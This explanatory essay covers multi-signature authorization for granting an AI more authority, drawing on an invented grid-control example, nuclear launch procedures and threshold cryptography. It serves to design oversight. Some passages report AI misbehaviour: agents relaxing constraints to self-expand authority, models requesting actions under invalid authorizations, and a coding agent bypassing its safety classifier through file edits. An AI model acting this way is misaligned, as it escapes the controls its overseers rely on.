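# Two-person rules and multi-key authorization for expanding AI authority

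## What it means to require several consents before an AI gets more authority

Multi-key authorization is a rule under which an important act takes effect only if several people consent to it. The simplest form is the two-person rule. For example, two officers must turn separate keys to launch a missile, and two bank employees who each have half of a combination must open a vault together. The same kind of rule can govern an AI system's authority, so that an owner who wants the AI to do more, or to do the same work with less human supervision, must first get several independent parties to agree. Few such rules exist for AI so far, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from nuclear weapons, cryptography and constitutions that only a large majority can amend.

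The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *dual authorization* as requiring at least two authorized persons, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task at hand. A second person who cannot tell a sound procedure from a faulty one can sign off but does not provide a check. This is a problem for AI because the people best placed to judge a system often work for the company that sells it.

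### Capability and authority

Capability is what a system can do, and authority is what it is permitted to do. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, point out that a system can perform a task accurately without having the right to, and can do harm while staying within its rights if someone defined them badly. Professional norms and personal accountability keep people from treating capability as authority. Software needs access controls for this, and without them it acts to the limit of its capability. A supplier can raise an AI system's capability overnight with an upgrade, but the system's authority should expand only when someone entitled to expand it does so.

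In the power industry, the difference between an AI assistant and an agent often depends on whether the system has permission to write data. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article, describes a control-room "agent" from the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST that can only read data in its pilots, and so works as an assistant. The article contrasts it with planning software at a distribution company that also writes to the company's records.

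Bucci and Lu also hold that a system that recommends has influence, and that only a system that executes exercises authority. The distinction is useful, but an AI that screens thousands of options and shows a person five of them has made most of the decision before the person looks.

### An AI in a grid control room

Suppose an AI advises the dispatchers at a company that runs a high-voltage power grid. When a line is about to overload, the AI recommends which substation switches to open or close to reroute power, and the dispatchers operate them. The company's owner proposes letting the AI operate the switches without asking the dispatchers. Five parties have a say in the decision: the company's chief engineer, the regulator, the AI supplier, an independent auditor and a consumer representative.

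The case is invented, but software that gives this kind of advice already exists. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that recommends switching plans to operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, for a part of the network with nine controllable substations. Fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. The human operator still chooses the plan, and this limits the tool. Operators have to understand each plan before they use it, and a fresh set every day would overload them, so the first deployment used a fixed shortlist that the team revised about once a month. An owner could easily conclude that the humans are the bottleneck. The savings can also be large. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found tools of this type partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators, with evidence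 that basic versions saved up to $100m.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) place GridOptions in the least autonomous of three modes, in which the AI assists and humans keep full control. They say operators can explore the more advanced modes only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. They do not specify who should judge whether it has.

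The Swiss transmission company has already let a tool move from advising to acting, for a different task. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its Optimizer, which advised operators on buying energy to keep supply and demand in balance, met with scepticism and was little used. The teams involved decided at a joint meeting to try it, and between January and May 2025 they turned it into an autopilot that selects and activates the energy by itself, while operators regularly check the results. Swissgrid reports that this went well. Its account mentions a decision inside the company but no outside party with the power to refuse.

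Six terms describe what a multi-key rule would add.

- A mandate is what an AI system may do, with which resources, and how far without a human decision. The grid AI's present mandate is to read network data and recommend switching plans.
- An expansion is any change that lets the AI do more, or do it with less human decision, than its mandate allowed before. Unasked switching is an expansion even if the AI would carry out exactly the plans it recommends today.
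- A withdrawal is any change that narrows or ends the mandate, such as a return to advice only.
- An approver is a person or body whose consent counts towards a decision on the mandate.
- A key is the physical or cryptographic means by which an approver's consent takes effect, for instance a smart card that produces a digital signature.
- An m-of-n threshold is a rule under which at least m of n approvers must consent. The example uses 4-of-5 for illustration; the right number depends on how likely the approvers are to fail, and to fail together.

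The chief engineer knows the network but works for the company making the proposal, and the supplier knows the AI but earns more if the customer relies on it more. At least two of the five approvers therefore start with a reason to say yes, so the group is less independent than its size suggests. The auditor can test what the engineer and the supplier claim. The regulator has a seat because the effects reach beyond the owner. In simulations that RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes, the performance of the whole grid began to slip as more operators acquired AI, since operators without it struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of the others. The consumer representative can look for problems that an engineer might not think to check, such as the possibility, also raised by RAND, that an AI would divert energy from older, less efficient homes if this made the grid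 perform better.

### How a single approver fails

If the chief engineer alone could approve the proposal, the decision could go wrong in at least five ways. She may be mistaken, because she assumes that results from a trial in a mild winter predict what would happen in an ice storm. She may be malicious and want the grid to fail. The supplier may bribe her, perhaps only with the prospect of a job. Her employer may coerce her by hinting at dismissal. Or someone may deceive her with doctored test records, which could come from the AI itself if she relies on its reports of its own performance.

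Requiring more approvers helps against bribery, threats, error and deception. Anyone who wants to get consent through bribes or threats has to reach several people, and each attempt is another chance for someone to report it. Against error and deception, the number of approvers matters much less than where they get their information. Two engineers who read the same flawed test report will probably make the same mistake, whereas an auditor who runs separate tests may catch it.

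Existing guidance leans towards the first sort of protection. NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, cites insider threats as the reason for requiring two people and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. Honest error and deception probably deserve at least as much attention in decisions about AI, because the approvers are judging something none of them fully understands.

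### One proposal from start to finish

A rule about expanding an AI's authority can be applied only if someone notices that a change is an expansion. The owner's proposal is an easy case, since recommending a switching action is plainly different from carrying it out. Other expansions look like maintenance. Viebahn and colleagues suggest that GridOptions could be improved by covering a larger network area, being used at other times in the operating process, and including redispatch, in which the operator changes the output of power stations. Each change would enlarge the system's mandate, but a software team could deliver it as an update.

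An AI's authority can expand without anyone proposing it. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual framework for AI agents in energy systems, considers the case where no plan satisfies every constraint. An agent that formulates its own planning problems may relax one of the constraints, exercising an authority that nobody granted. The safety check then misses the change because it runs against the altered problem. The paper also recommends that operators revalidate an agent's level of autonomy whenever its tools or memory change.

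**Proposal.** The owner writes down what the AI would be allowed to do, at which substations, under what conditions, for how long, and what would end the permission. The AI should have no part in opening the procedure. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes an access system in which AI agents cannot start a multi-party approval, however good their record, so that they can never authorize themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to other agents. Without such a limit, the grid AI could hand its switching rights to a second system that the approvers had never examined.

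The approvers decide on the mandate as a whole. If they had to consent to every switching operation, the congestion would often last longer than their deliberations, and their consent would soon mean little. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this weakening of consent as consent fatigue, in which people who face a stream of permission requests begin to approve them by reflex, and security gets worse.

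Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of what approvers might ask for. Their scale has five levels of authority: read-only access, advice, choosing which constraints to relax without executing anything, execution within set bounds, and supervised operation of the whole process. The owner's proposal would move the grid AI from advice directly to execution, and an approver could reasonably ask why it should skip the level between. Before an agent executes anything, Zhang and colleagues would require proof that it stays within limits throughout a switching sequence, because a sequence can overload a line partway through and still leave the network in a safe state. They also want the evidence to come from rare operating conditions and would not count accumulated running hours. This seems right for a grid, where performance on ordinary days reveals little about performance in dangerous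 conditions. Nobody has yet tried the scale on a working network, so approvers can use it to decide what to ask but not to judge how much the answers are worth.

**Separate decisions.** Each approver then studies the evidence and decides, with written reasons, before learning what the others think. If the regulator defers to the auditor and the auditor has deferred to the chief engineer, all three consents rest on the engineer's judgement. The NIST condition also applies here. The consumer representative may be unable to assess a switching sequence, but can assess whether the trial recorded which districts lost power, and needs enough access and advice to do that properly.

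**Enforcement.** Suppose four of the five consent, but the owner's technicians could have given the AI control of the switches all along by editing a configuration file. The consents were then only advisory. Bucci and Lu treat confusing a policy with its enforcement as a common source of failure. In the example, the substation controls would accept a command from the AI only under a current grant with four valid signatures. Bucci and Lu want the controls to refuse by default if they cannot verify the grant, even when a network outage prevents the check. The drawback on a power grid is that an outage may coincide with a storm, and the controls would then refuse the AI's commands just when the dispatchers are busiest.

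An AI's authority may need to be withdrawn, since a grant that was sensible in January may not be sensible in October. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) frames the question as what an agent should currently be allowed to do. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate), lists models that drift over time among the main risks in industrial control. If the auditor finds after a year that the AI's switching has become worse since a neighbouring operator rebuilt its lines, someone must have the power to return the AI to giving only advice, the substation controls must stop accepting its commands, and the dispatchers must take over.

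Withdrawing the AI's authority and returning control to the dispatchers can both go wrong. Bucci and Lu note that a withdrawal may arrive while an action is under way, and a half-finished switching sequence may be worse than either a finished one or none, so the grant should specify in advance whether the AI completes it. The dispatchers may also have lost the skill to take over. Zhang and colleagues expect this skill to decay unnoticed while everything runs smoothly, and they propose regular drills in which the operator disconnects the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over in the time available.

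The number of consents required also matters. NIST advises organizations to weigh the risk of two-person controls where public safety may need an immediate response. If a rule required four consents to withdraw authority as well as to expand it, any two approvers could keep a failing AI in charge of the switches, and the supplier would have a commercial reason to be one of the two.

A multi-key rule is therefore worth the delay it causes only if it still works when an interested party can mislead the approvers or capture them (gain control of them or their posts), and if it doesn't make withdrawing authority as hard as expanding it. A rule can resist deception and capture but still make withdrawal too slow, since even five honest and well-informed approvers might need a week to agree that the AI should stop.

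## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The United States has kept its land-based nuclear missiles under a multi-key rule since the Cold War, and few such rules have had as much engineering behind them. The launch controls are an example of how an organization can make it physically very hard for one person to act alone. They are less useful as a guide to how several people should judge a proposal, because the officers who turn the keys don't decide whether to launch.

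### From the order to the launch

The current missile, the Minuteman III, sits in an underground silo. Two officers at a time run each underground launch control center, and five of these crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. When the president orders a strike, a command center at the Pentagon turns the order into an encrypted message about 150 characters long. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists report, the message contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is authentic, and codes that unlock the missiles.

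The crew first checks that the message is genuine by comparing its codes with those on sealed cards, which are kept in a safe with two locks so that neither officer can reach them alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) require both officers to authenticate the order before the crew sends an enabling or launch command.

The officers then enter the strike plan and the unlock code, which enables the missiles. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the Air Force's press office, Wiese quotes a code controller who compares this step to cocking a pistol. An enabled missile can accept a launch command but does not launch until it receives one.

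The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure at Delta One, a control center that is now part of a historic site. The officers took two keys from a red safe, strapped themselves into their chairs, read the codes aloud to each other and turned the keys in unison. The key switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. On the consoles Wiese describes, the crew must turn a key and three other switches at the same moment, which one person cannot do with two hands.

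The key turn counts as only one vote, and the missiles do not launch until a second vote comes from another control center or an airborne command post. Before voting, the second crew receives the order separately and checks it against its own cards.

The other crews can also stop a launch that nobody ordered. Under the 1996 rules, at least two centers must normally be able to monitor each missile and block a launch command to it. A crew that sees signs of an enabling or launch command but has no authenticated order must start blocking at once. The rules also include a "one-vote timer", set to at least 30 minutes on some missile systems and at least six hours on another, which gives the other crews time to notice a lone command. The wording suggests that a lone command would take effect when the timer ran out if nobody intervened. That would let one surviving center launch after an attack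 had destroyed the rest. Wiese quotes an officer who insists that one crew can't launch by itself, which can still be true as long as the other crews are at their posts to block the command.

### Guarding against a refusal

The Air Force wants the missiles to launch on a valid order (positive control) as much as it wants them not to launch without one (nuclear surety). The voting rule serves both aims. A launch takes two votes out of five, so a single crew cannot easily launch without authorization and cannot hold up the others by withholding its vote. If one center tries to block an authorized launch, several others can override it.

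An authorized launch needs both officers in only two centers, four people in all, but preventing it would require at least one officer in each of four centers to refuse. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would still launch if three whole crews, six officers, refused. Wiese adds that if someone had compromised every crew in the complex, an aircraft could launch any missiles set to accept its radio signals.

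The military also estimates the probability that its crews will receive a valid order and complete every step it requires, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The analysis notes that this estimate is kept separate from weapon reliability figures, so the chance that the whole chain works remains unknown.

A low threshold makes sense for a weapon meant to convince an enemy that retaliation is certain. That reasoning doesn't apply to the grid company, which would lose only some months of savings if approval were withheld. Anyone who borrows the missile force's two-of-five threshold is adopting a number that its designers chose partly to make refusal ineffective.

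### Locks with the code kept elsewhere

Two keys in the same room protect against one bad officer but not against two who collude. A permissive action link addresses this by fitting the weapon, or the equipment that arms it, with a lock that opens only with a code, which can be kept from the custodians.

The links spread because of American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces would have delivered. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*. It committed the government to buying the devices for all nuclear weapons it had sent or would send to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, estimated the cost at about $23 million and expected the work to finish in August 1964.

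In his advice to Kennedy, Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest. It might stop a single psychotic individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle, or keep a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing measures already went some way towards the first, and that nobody could fully achieve the last without a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

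He also saw that the control a lock provides depends on who holds its code. Any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon, in which case the weapon would be as ready for use as before. He meant this to reassure commanders who worried about delay, but it also means that a government could install every lock and gain very little control.

Something similar seems to have happened with the Minuteman missile, which the 1962 order did not cover. In August 1963, *Permissive link for Minuteman* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1963) postponed a decision until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles did get a panel with an eight-digit code, but Blair (2015), a former launch officer turned Princeton researcher, maintained that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that he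 had asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, about the locks, and that McNamara had thought they were working as intended.

The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair answered with the Air Force's manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 lists eight zeros as the panel's normal setting, and its launch checklist includes a step for flipping the enabling switch but none for entering a code. The March 1978 checklist includes a step for entering the code. Blair also quoted the official history of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that ran the missiles, which describes a 1977 program to remove the enabling code from the control centers. After that, crews received the code only with the launch order.

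The documents Blair quotes support him on the important point, that before 1977 the crews already had on site whatever they needed to enable their missiles. The Air Force's denial might still be true on a narrow reading, since no one ever launched a Minuteman in war and a setting that everybody knows doesn't really count as a code.

The change was partly meant to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, and it proposed letting one officer sleep on duty. A sleeping officer cannot watch a colleague, so the command needed a technical barrier to compensate. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules.

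### Keeping the key holders reliable

The military also screens everyone with access to nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program checks their health, conduct and home life, and supervisors can suspend someone's access without treating the suspension as a punishment. According to Wiese, the program screens for people who might launch without an order and for people who might not turn the key when ordered. It therefore treats strong doubts about launching as a defect in an officer.

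Screening hasn't prevented lapses. The 1996 rules let one officer sleep, but both must be awake when the center's blast door is open, since an intruder could otherwise reach the controls. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crews deliberately broke this rule twice in 2013, at Minot in North Dakota in April and at Malmstrom in Montana in May. Each time, the officer who should have stopped the violation took part in it. The Air Force punished all four officers, and the general in charge blamed poor discipline rather than poor training.

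In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed a larger failure at Malmstrom, where launch officers had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test. It first implicated 34 officers, and by the end of the month 92, about half of the launch officers at the base. Some had cheated, and others had known and not reported it. Nobody tried to launch a missile, and cheating on a test is much less serious than plotting to do so. But two-person control relies on each officer reporting the other, and dozens of these officers hadn't reported their colleagues.

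Smaller lapses are common. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from broken equipment to intentional violations of safety rules. The total is a poor measure of danger because it mixes trivial faults with serious ones, but it suggests that people will become lax about a rule they follow every day for decades. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that extra safeguards can also make people less careful.

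### Valid orders and unwise ones

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for Minuteman duty, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from the course and later moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. At his hearing it argued that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. He lost and left the service in 1975. Hering maintained that he had never said he would refuse an order, and that he had assumed some check on the president existed and only wanted to know what it was.

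There was none he could have relied on. The code on the sealed card shows that an order came through the proper channel, not why it was given. Knight-Boyle explains that a crew in a bunker cannot even tell whether the country is under attack, so it has no basis for judging whether the order is lawful. Military law requires the officers to refuse an illegal order, but they presume that one arriving through the chain of command is legal. Only senior officers at the command center and at Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, are in a position to question it.

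The president can order a nuclear strike without consulting his advisers, or even if all of them object. Harry Truman reserved the decision for himself partly to keep it from a trigger-happy general, and a 1948 policy made this formal. Later, the case for sole authority became speed, because a president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair (2020) suggests in *Loose Cannons* that in those minutes the warning and planning process could override the president's judgment as easily as the president could override the military's.

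Officials have improvised checks on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior, told commanders to bring any launch order to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a similar instruction in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the legal power to stop an order. At a Senate hearing in 2017 Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said he would tell a president who insisted on a doubtful strike that he was not ready to proceed, but that he didn't know what would happen next.

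That week, *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposed adding two officials to the procedure for a US first use of nuclear weapons. The secretary of defense would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. An alternate could stand in for either. Certification would not be required under enemy attack, so it wouldn't slow retaliation. It would also make it harder for an impostor or hacker to send a false order, and an officer who refused to carry out an order could point to an official's written refusal to certify it.

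Knight-Boyle argues that this and similar plans would require someone to decide whether the country was under attack, and that a dispute over this could confuse the chain of command. The plans would also in practice give unelected officials a veto over the president, which she regards as a constitutional and democratic problem. She objects to two-person control in general because an official the president appointed is unlikely to restrain him, and because the country might be unable to respond if that official were dead or out of reach.

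The last of these objections hardly applies to Betts and Waxman's proposal, which exempts retaliation and provides for alternates. The objection about appointees is stronger, though Schlesinger tried to restrain Nixon, who could have fired him. The boundary problem is the most serious. A president who wants to strike first will usually say that the enemy is about to, and Betts and Waxman concede that extra steps could do harm when a strike is genuinely preemptive. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that the only real remedy is to eliminate them.

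### Applying this to an AI's authority

The missile system has one approver and many people who check that he has approved. Whether a code is valid has a definite answer, so two officers can verify it as well as five could, and it does no harm that both learned the procedure from the same instructors. There is no definite answer to whether the grid company's AI should operate switches by itself, so it is a weakness if the approvers all think alike. A company that copied the launch procedure could end up with five people confirming that the chief executive had signed the proposal, and none of them judging whether it was a good one.

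The physical controls carry over much better. A Minuteman crew can't launch its missile without a code that someone else holds. The signed grant in the grid example works the same way, provided that nobody can produce one from anything stored on site. The story of the zeros suggests testing the lock. McNamara thought the missiles were locked, and trying to enable one in a test without the right code would have shown whether they were. The auditor in the grid example could ask the AI to send a switching command under a grant that has expired or has only three of the four required signatures, and see whether the switch moves.

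Betts and Waxman's certificates also have the advantage that each official answers only one narrow question within their own job. The attorney general, for example, is not asked about strategy. Approvers of AI authority could divide part of their work the same way, with the auditor certifying that the trial data are genuine and the regulator certifying that the grant of authority is lawful. Someone would still have to judge whether the grant is wise, as the president would for a nuclear launch.

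The closest nuclear parallel to expanding an AI's authority is predelegation, in which presidents authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower began in April 1956 with air defense against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 some commanders could also respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. The justification was that communications were too slow for a president to decide each case. The standing orders came to include an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This order stayed in force until 1968, when Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise it.

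Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last formal predelegation to about 1992, some 36 years after the first. Kehler told her that officials gradually decided the risks outweighed the benefits, and the authority, which had been granted quickly, was withdrawn slowly. Better warning and communications also made the withdrawal easier, because they removed the delay that had justified predelegation. When the grid company's owner argues that the dispatchers are too slow, the approvers might first ask whether better displays or a larger night shift would make them fast enough.

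Nuclear custody is least useful as a model when the thing being controlled takes part in the decision. A warhead cannot try to persuade its custodians. It stays as the technicians left it, and the officers learn its condition from instruments that other people built and tested. The grid AI, however, might offer a plausible reason for the one bad night in February and answer the consumer representative's questions more patiently than the chief engineer does. Its supplier could also replace the model between the vote and the first switching operation, so the approvers would have to name the version they examined when they consent, and the substation controls would have to distinguish that version from its successor.

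## Multisignature keys and how they can bind an AI's permissions

Substation controls can distinguish an approved version of the grid AI from its successor if they receive the approvers' consent as a digital signature. To sign a document, a key holder puts it through a calculation that uses a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result, and the check fails if a single character of the document has changed. Under a multisignature rule, no key holder can produce a valid authorization alone. The mathematics behind such rules is sound and more than forty years old, and the largest losses involved failures in the arrangements around it.

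### Splitting a secret among several people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of padlocks. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To share the secret 7 among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three people's shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, which becomes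 2, and f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

Any two people can now find the line's value at zero. The first and second compute 2·f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The second and third compute 3·f(2) − 2·f(3) = 6 − 10 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

One person alone learns nothing about the secret. The holder of the share 10 knows one point on the line, but every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 4 would need a slope of 6. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets are equally likely. This secrecy depends on using remainders. In ordinary whole numbers, the second person's share would be 13, and that person would know the secret was odd, because subtracting twice the slope from 13 always leaves an odd number. Real keys use a modulus more than 70 digits long, so nobody can try every candidate.

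For higher thresholds, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line. A four-of-five scheme needs a cubic, which takes at least four points to determine.

The dealer can change the shares without changing the secret. With a new line, f(x) = 7 + 5x, the shares become 1, 6 and 0. Someone who stole the first person's old share and the second person's new one would compute 2·10 − 6 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11 instead of 7. Shamir recommended changing the shares frequently so that a thief could not combine shares stolen over the years. But two former approvers who kept shares of the same line could still recover the 7, so after enough turnover the group needs a new key as well as new shares.

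Shamir imagined company executives signing checks this way. Each would carry a card with one share, and a machine that read any three cards would rebuild the signing key, sign the check and destroy the key. He noted that the machine holds no secrets between uses, so it doesn't need protection against inspection. But it briefly contains the whole key, so a tampered-with machine could keep a copy.

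### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature lets approvers sign together without combining their key shares. The best-documented scheme is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591). Each approver computes with their own share on their own device and sends out only a partial result. The partial results add up to an ordinary signature.

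With the numbers above, a lone signer whose key is 7 makes a Schnorr signature by picking a random number r and computing r + c × 7. The challenge c comes from the document, the public key and a public value that depends on r. If r is 4 and c is 5, the result is 39, or 6 modulo 11.

Suppose the first two approvers sign together, and their random numbers are 6 and 9, which add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11. The first multiplies her share, 10, by 2, as in the recovery formula, and computes 6 + 5 × 20 = 106, or 7 modulo 11. The second multiplies his share, 2, by −1 and computes 9 − 5 × 2 = −1, or 10 modulo 11. The sum is 17, or 6 modulo 11, the same as the lone signer's result. Nobody computed the full key, 7, and the random numbers hide each share from whoever adds the results.

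FROST gives each signer two random numbers and ties one of them to the document and to the list of participants, which blocks a forgery attack that threatened earlier schemes. In the first of two signing rounds, the signers send a coordinator public commitments to their random numbers. In the second, the coordinator sends them the document and everyone's commitments, and they return their partial signatures. An attacker who controls the coordinator and all but one of the required signers still can't forge a signature.

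If a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, that dealer has held the whole key and must be relied on to delete it. For the grid company, the dealer would be the supplier or the owner's IT department, and neither should ever hold the whole key. The approvers can avoid this by generating the shares jointly, which Connolly and colleagues allow without specifying a method.

FROST also has practical weaknesses. A signer who reuses a random number can reveal their key share. A single chosen signer can stall the process by refusing to respond or sending invalid data. The coordinator can trace a malformed partial signature to its sender and start again with someone else, but a four-of-five group has only one substitute. FROST would not withstand a large quantum computer either, which matters for controls that may stay in a substation for decades.

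RFC 9591 is an informational document, not a standard. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to propose designs for public evaluation. NIST reports 60 preview entries, including FROST and many schemes meant to resist quantum computers, but the teams have not yet submitted their full specifications.

Plain separate signatures may be better for the grid company. A FROST signature looks exactly like one person's signature, so an outsider cannot tell which four approvers consented. That is useful to a bank that wants privacy, but the public should be able to find out who let an AI operate the switches. Separate signatures are longer and slower to check, which hardly matters for a grant that the approvers issue once a year.

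### Which groups may sign

A rule such as "four of five" treats all approvers as interchangeable. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general description, listing for each protected action the *qualified signer sets*, which are the groups whose joint signatures are enough to authorize it. Any collection of signers that contains at least one of these groups can authorize the action.

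The four-of-five rule in the grid example has five such sets, each leaving out one approver, so a proposal can pass without the regulator or without the auditor. To require both, the company could list only the three sets that contain the regulator, the auditor and two of the other three approvers. A proposal would still need four signatures, but the supplier, the chief engineer and the consumer representative could no longer pass one with only the regulator's or only the auditor's signature.

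Zhu and colleagues call the size of the smallest qualified set the *authority cut*, which is the least number of key holders an attacker must corrupt to get a false claim authorized. A single-signer rule has a cut of one, and a two-of-three rule has a cut of two. The cut can be much lower than a rule's name suggests. Shamir proposed giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one, under a threshold of three. Any three executives can then sign, but the president can also sign alone, so the cut is one.

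The measure assumes that each credential is under separate control, that no one shares or forges one, that honest signers refuse to sign claims they can't support, and that the device checking the signatures is sound. These assumptions are easy to break. If one person can use two of the credentials, for example, the real cut is lower than the calculated one.

### What the signature has to cover

Zhu and colleagues require a signature to cover the exact action, the object it affects, the version, the scope and the period in which it is valid. Without these details, a signature on the sentence "the grid AI may operate switches" would be valid for any switch, any model and any year. Multiple signatures from the same person count as one.

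For the grid AI, the signed grant would list the permitted substations and commands, and the controls would reject any others. The grant would also include a fingerprint of the model, a short number computed from its trained parameters (the weights) that changes if any weight changes. The supplier's next upgrade would then fail the fingerprint check until the approvers had examined it. The fingerprint should also cover the AI's instructions and list of tools, since an operator can change what an AI does without touching its weights. A serial number would stop anyone from reusing an old grant after the approvers had replaced it with a narrower one.

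The grant also needs an end. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) discusses a formal argument that time limits suit fast software badly. An agent that makes 100 requests a second under a one-minute permit can make up to 6,000 requests after its owner changes his mind, whereas a permit for 50 requests would cap the number at 50. A switching AI acts rarely enough that an expiry date would provide most of the protection, but a limit on the number of operations would be easy to add and would reveal unusual activity.

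Tallam also asks what happens when one agent passes a task to another. The second agent might inherit the first agent's authority, keep only its own, or have none. In one design he surveys, each request carries a token, and every agent in the chain can add restrictions to the token but cannot remove any. The developer reported that in its own tests the design rejected all 600 attempted attacks and checking a token took about a twentieth of a millisecond. These results suggest that speed is no reason to skip the check.

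A signed grant can control an AI in at least three places. It can control the AI's credentials, if the service that issues its passwords and tokens requires a current grant and makes them expire quickly. It can control tools, if each tool checks the grant before acting, as the substation controls do. It can also control the weights, if the company stores them encrypted and the approvers hold shares of the decryption key. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), the notice for a conference talk, explains that threshold methods can decrypt as well as sign without rebuilding the key. Designs for AI chips whose rules only a quorum can update would extend the idea to hardware.

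Encrypting the weights lets the approvers control which model starts, and where. Once the model is running, its decrypted weights are in the computer's memory and the approvers' key shares no longer affect it. So the grid company would still need the check at the switches.

The signature check belongs in the tool because the AI may ignore it. Zhu and colleagues gave four language models invalid authorizations for actions such as issuing a payment, in cases where the claim behind the request was false. Llama 4 Maverick still requested the action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool blocked every request because the researchers had built it to reject invalid signatures, so the informative result is how often two of the models would have gone ahead.

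A tool that doesn't check the grant offers no protection. Tallam cites an evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks to test the permission system in Claude Code, a coding agent. The agent made 36.8% of its changes by editing files, a route that the system's safety classifier did not cover. The grid company would have to find every route a command can take to a switch, including the maintenance laptop and the supplier's remote connection.

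The check also can't establish that a grant is wise or that the evidence behind it is true. When Zhu and colleagues simulated enough corrupted signers to meet the threshold, the false claim went through every time, and with fewer it never did. They ran this test on one model, selected partly for its behavior in a pilot, so the result shows that the mechanism works but is weak evidence about models in general. In another experiment, signed and delegated approval made two models 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose a protected action when the claim was false. The increases were similar when the claim was true, so the approval made the models trust claims more without helping them tell which were true.

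### What developers do with model weights

AI companies already use a two-person rule, though for a different purpose. In a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, recommended "multi-party authorization to AI-critical infrastructure design". Nobody would have standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needed access would give a business reason and ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way and argued that small AI labs could too. A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights recommended that developers keep copies on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access.

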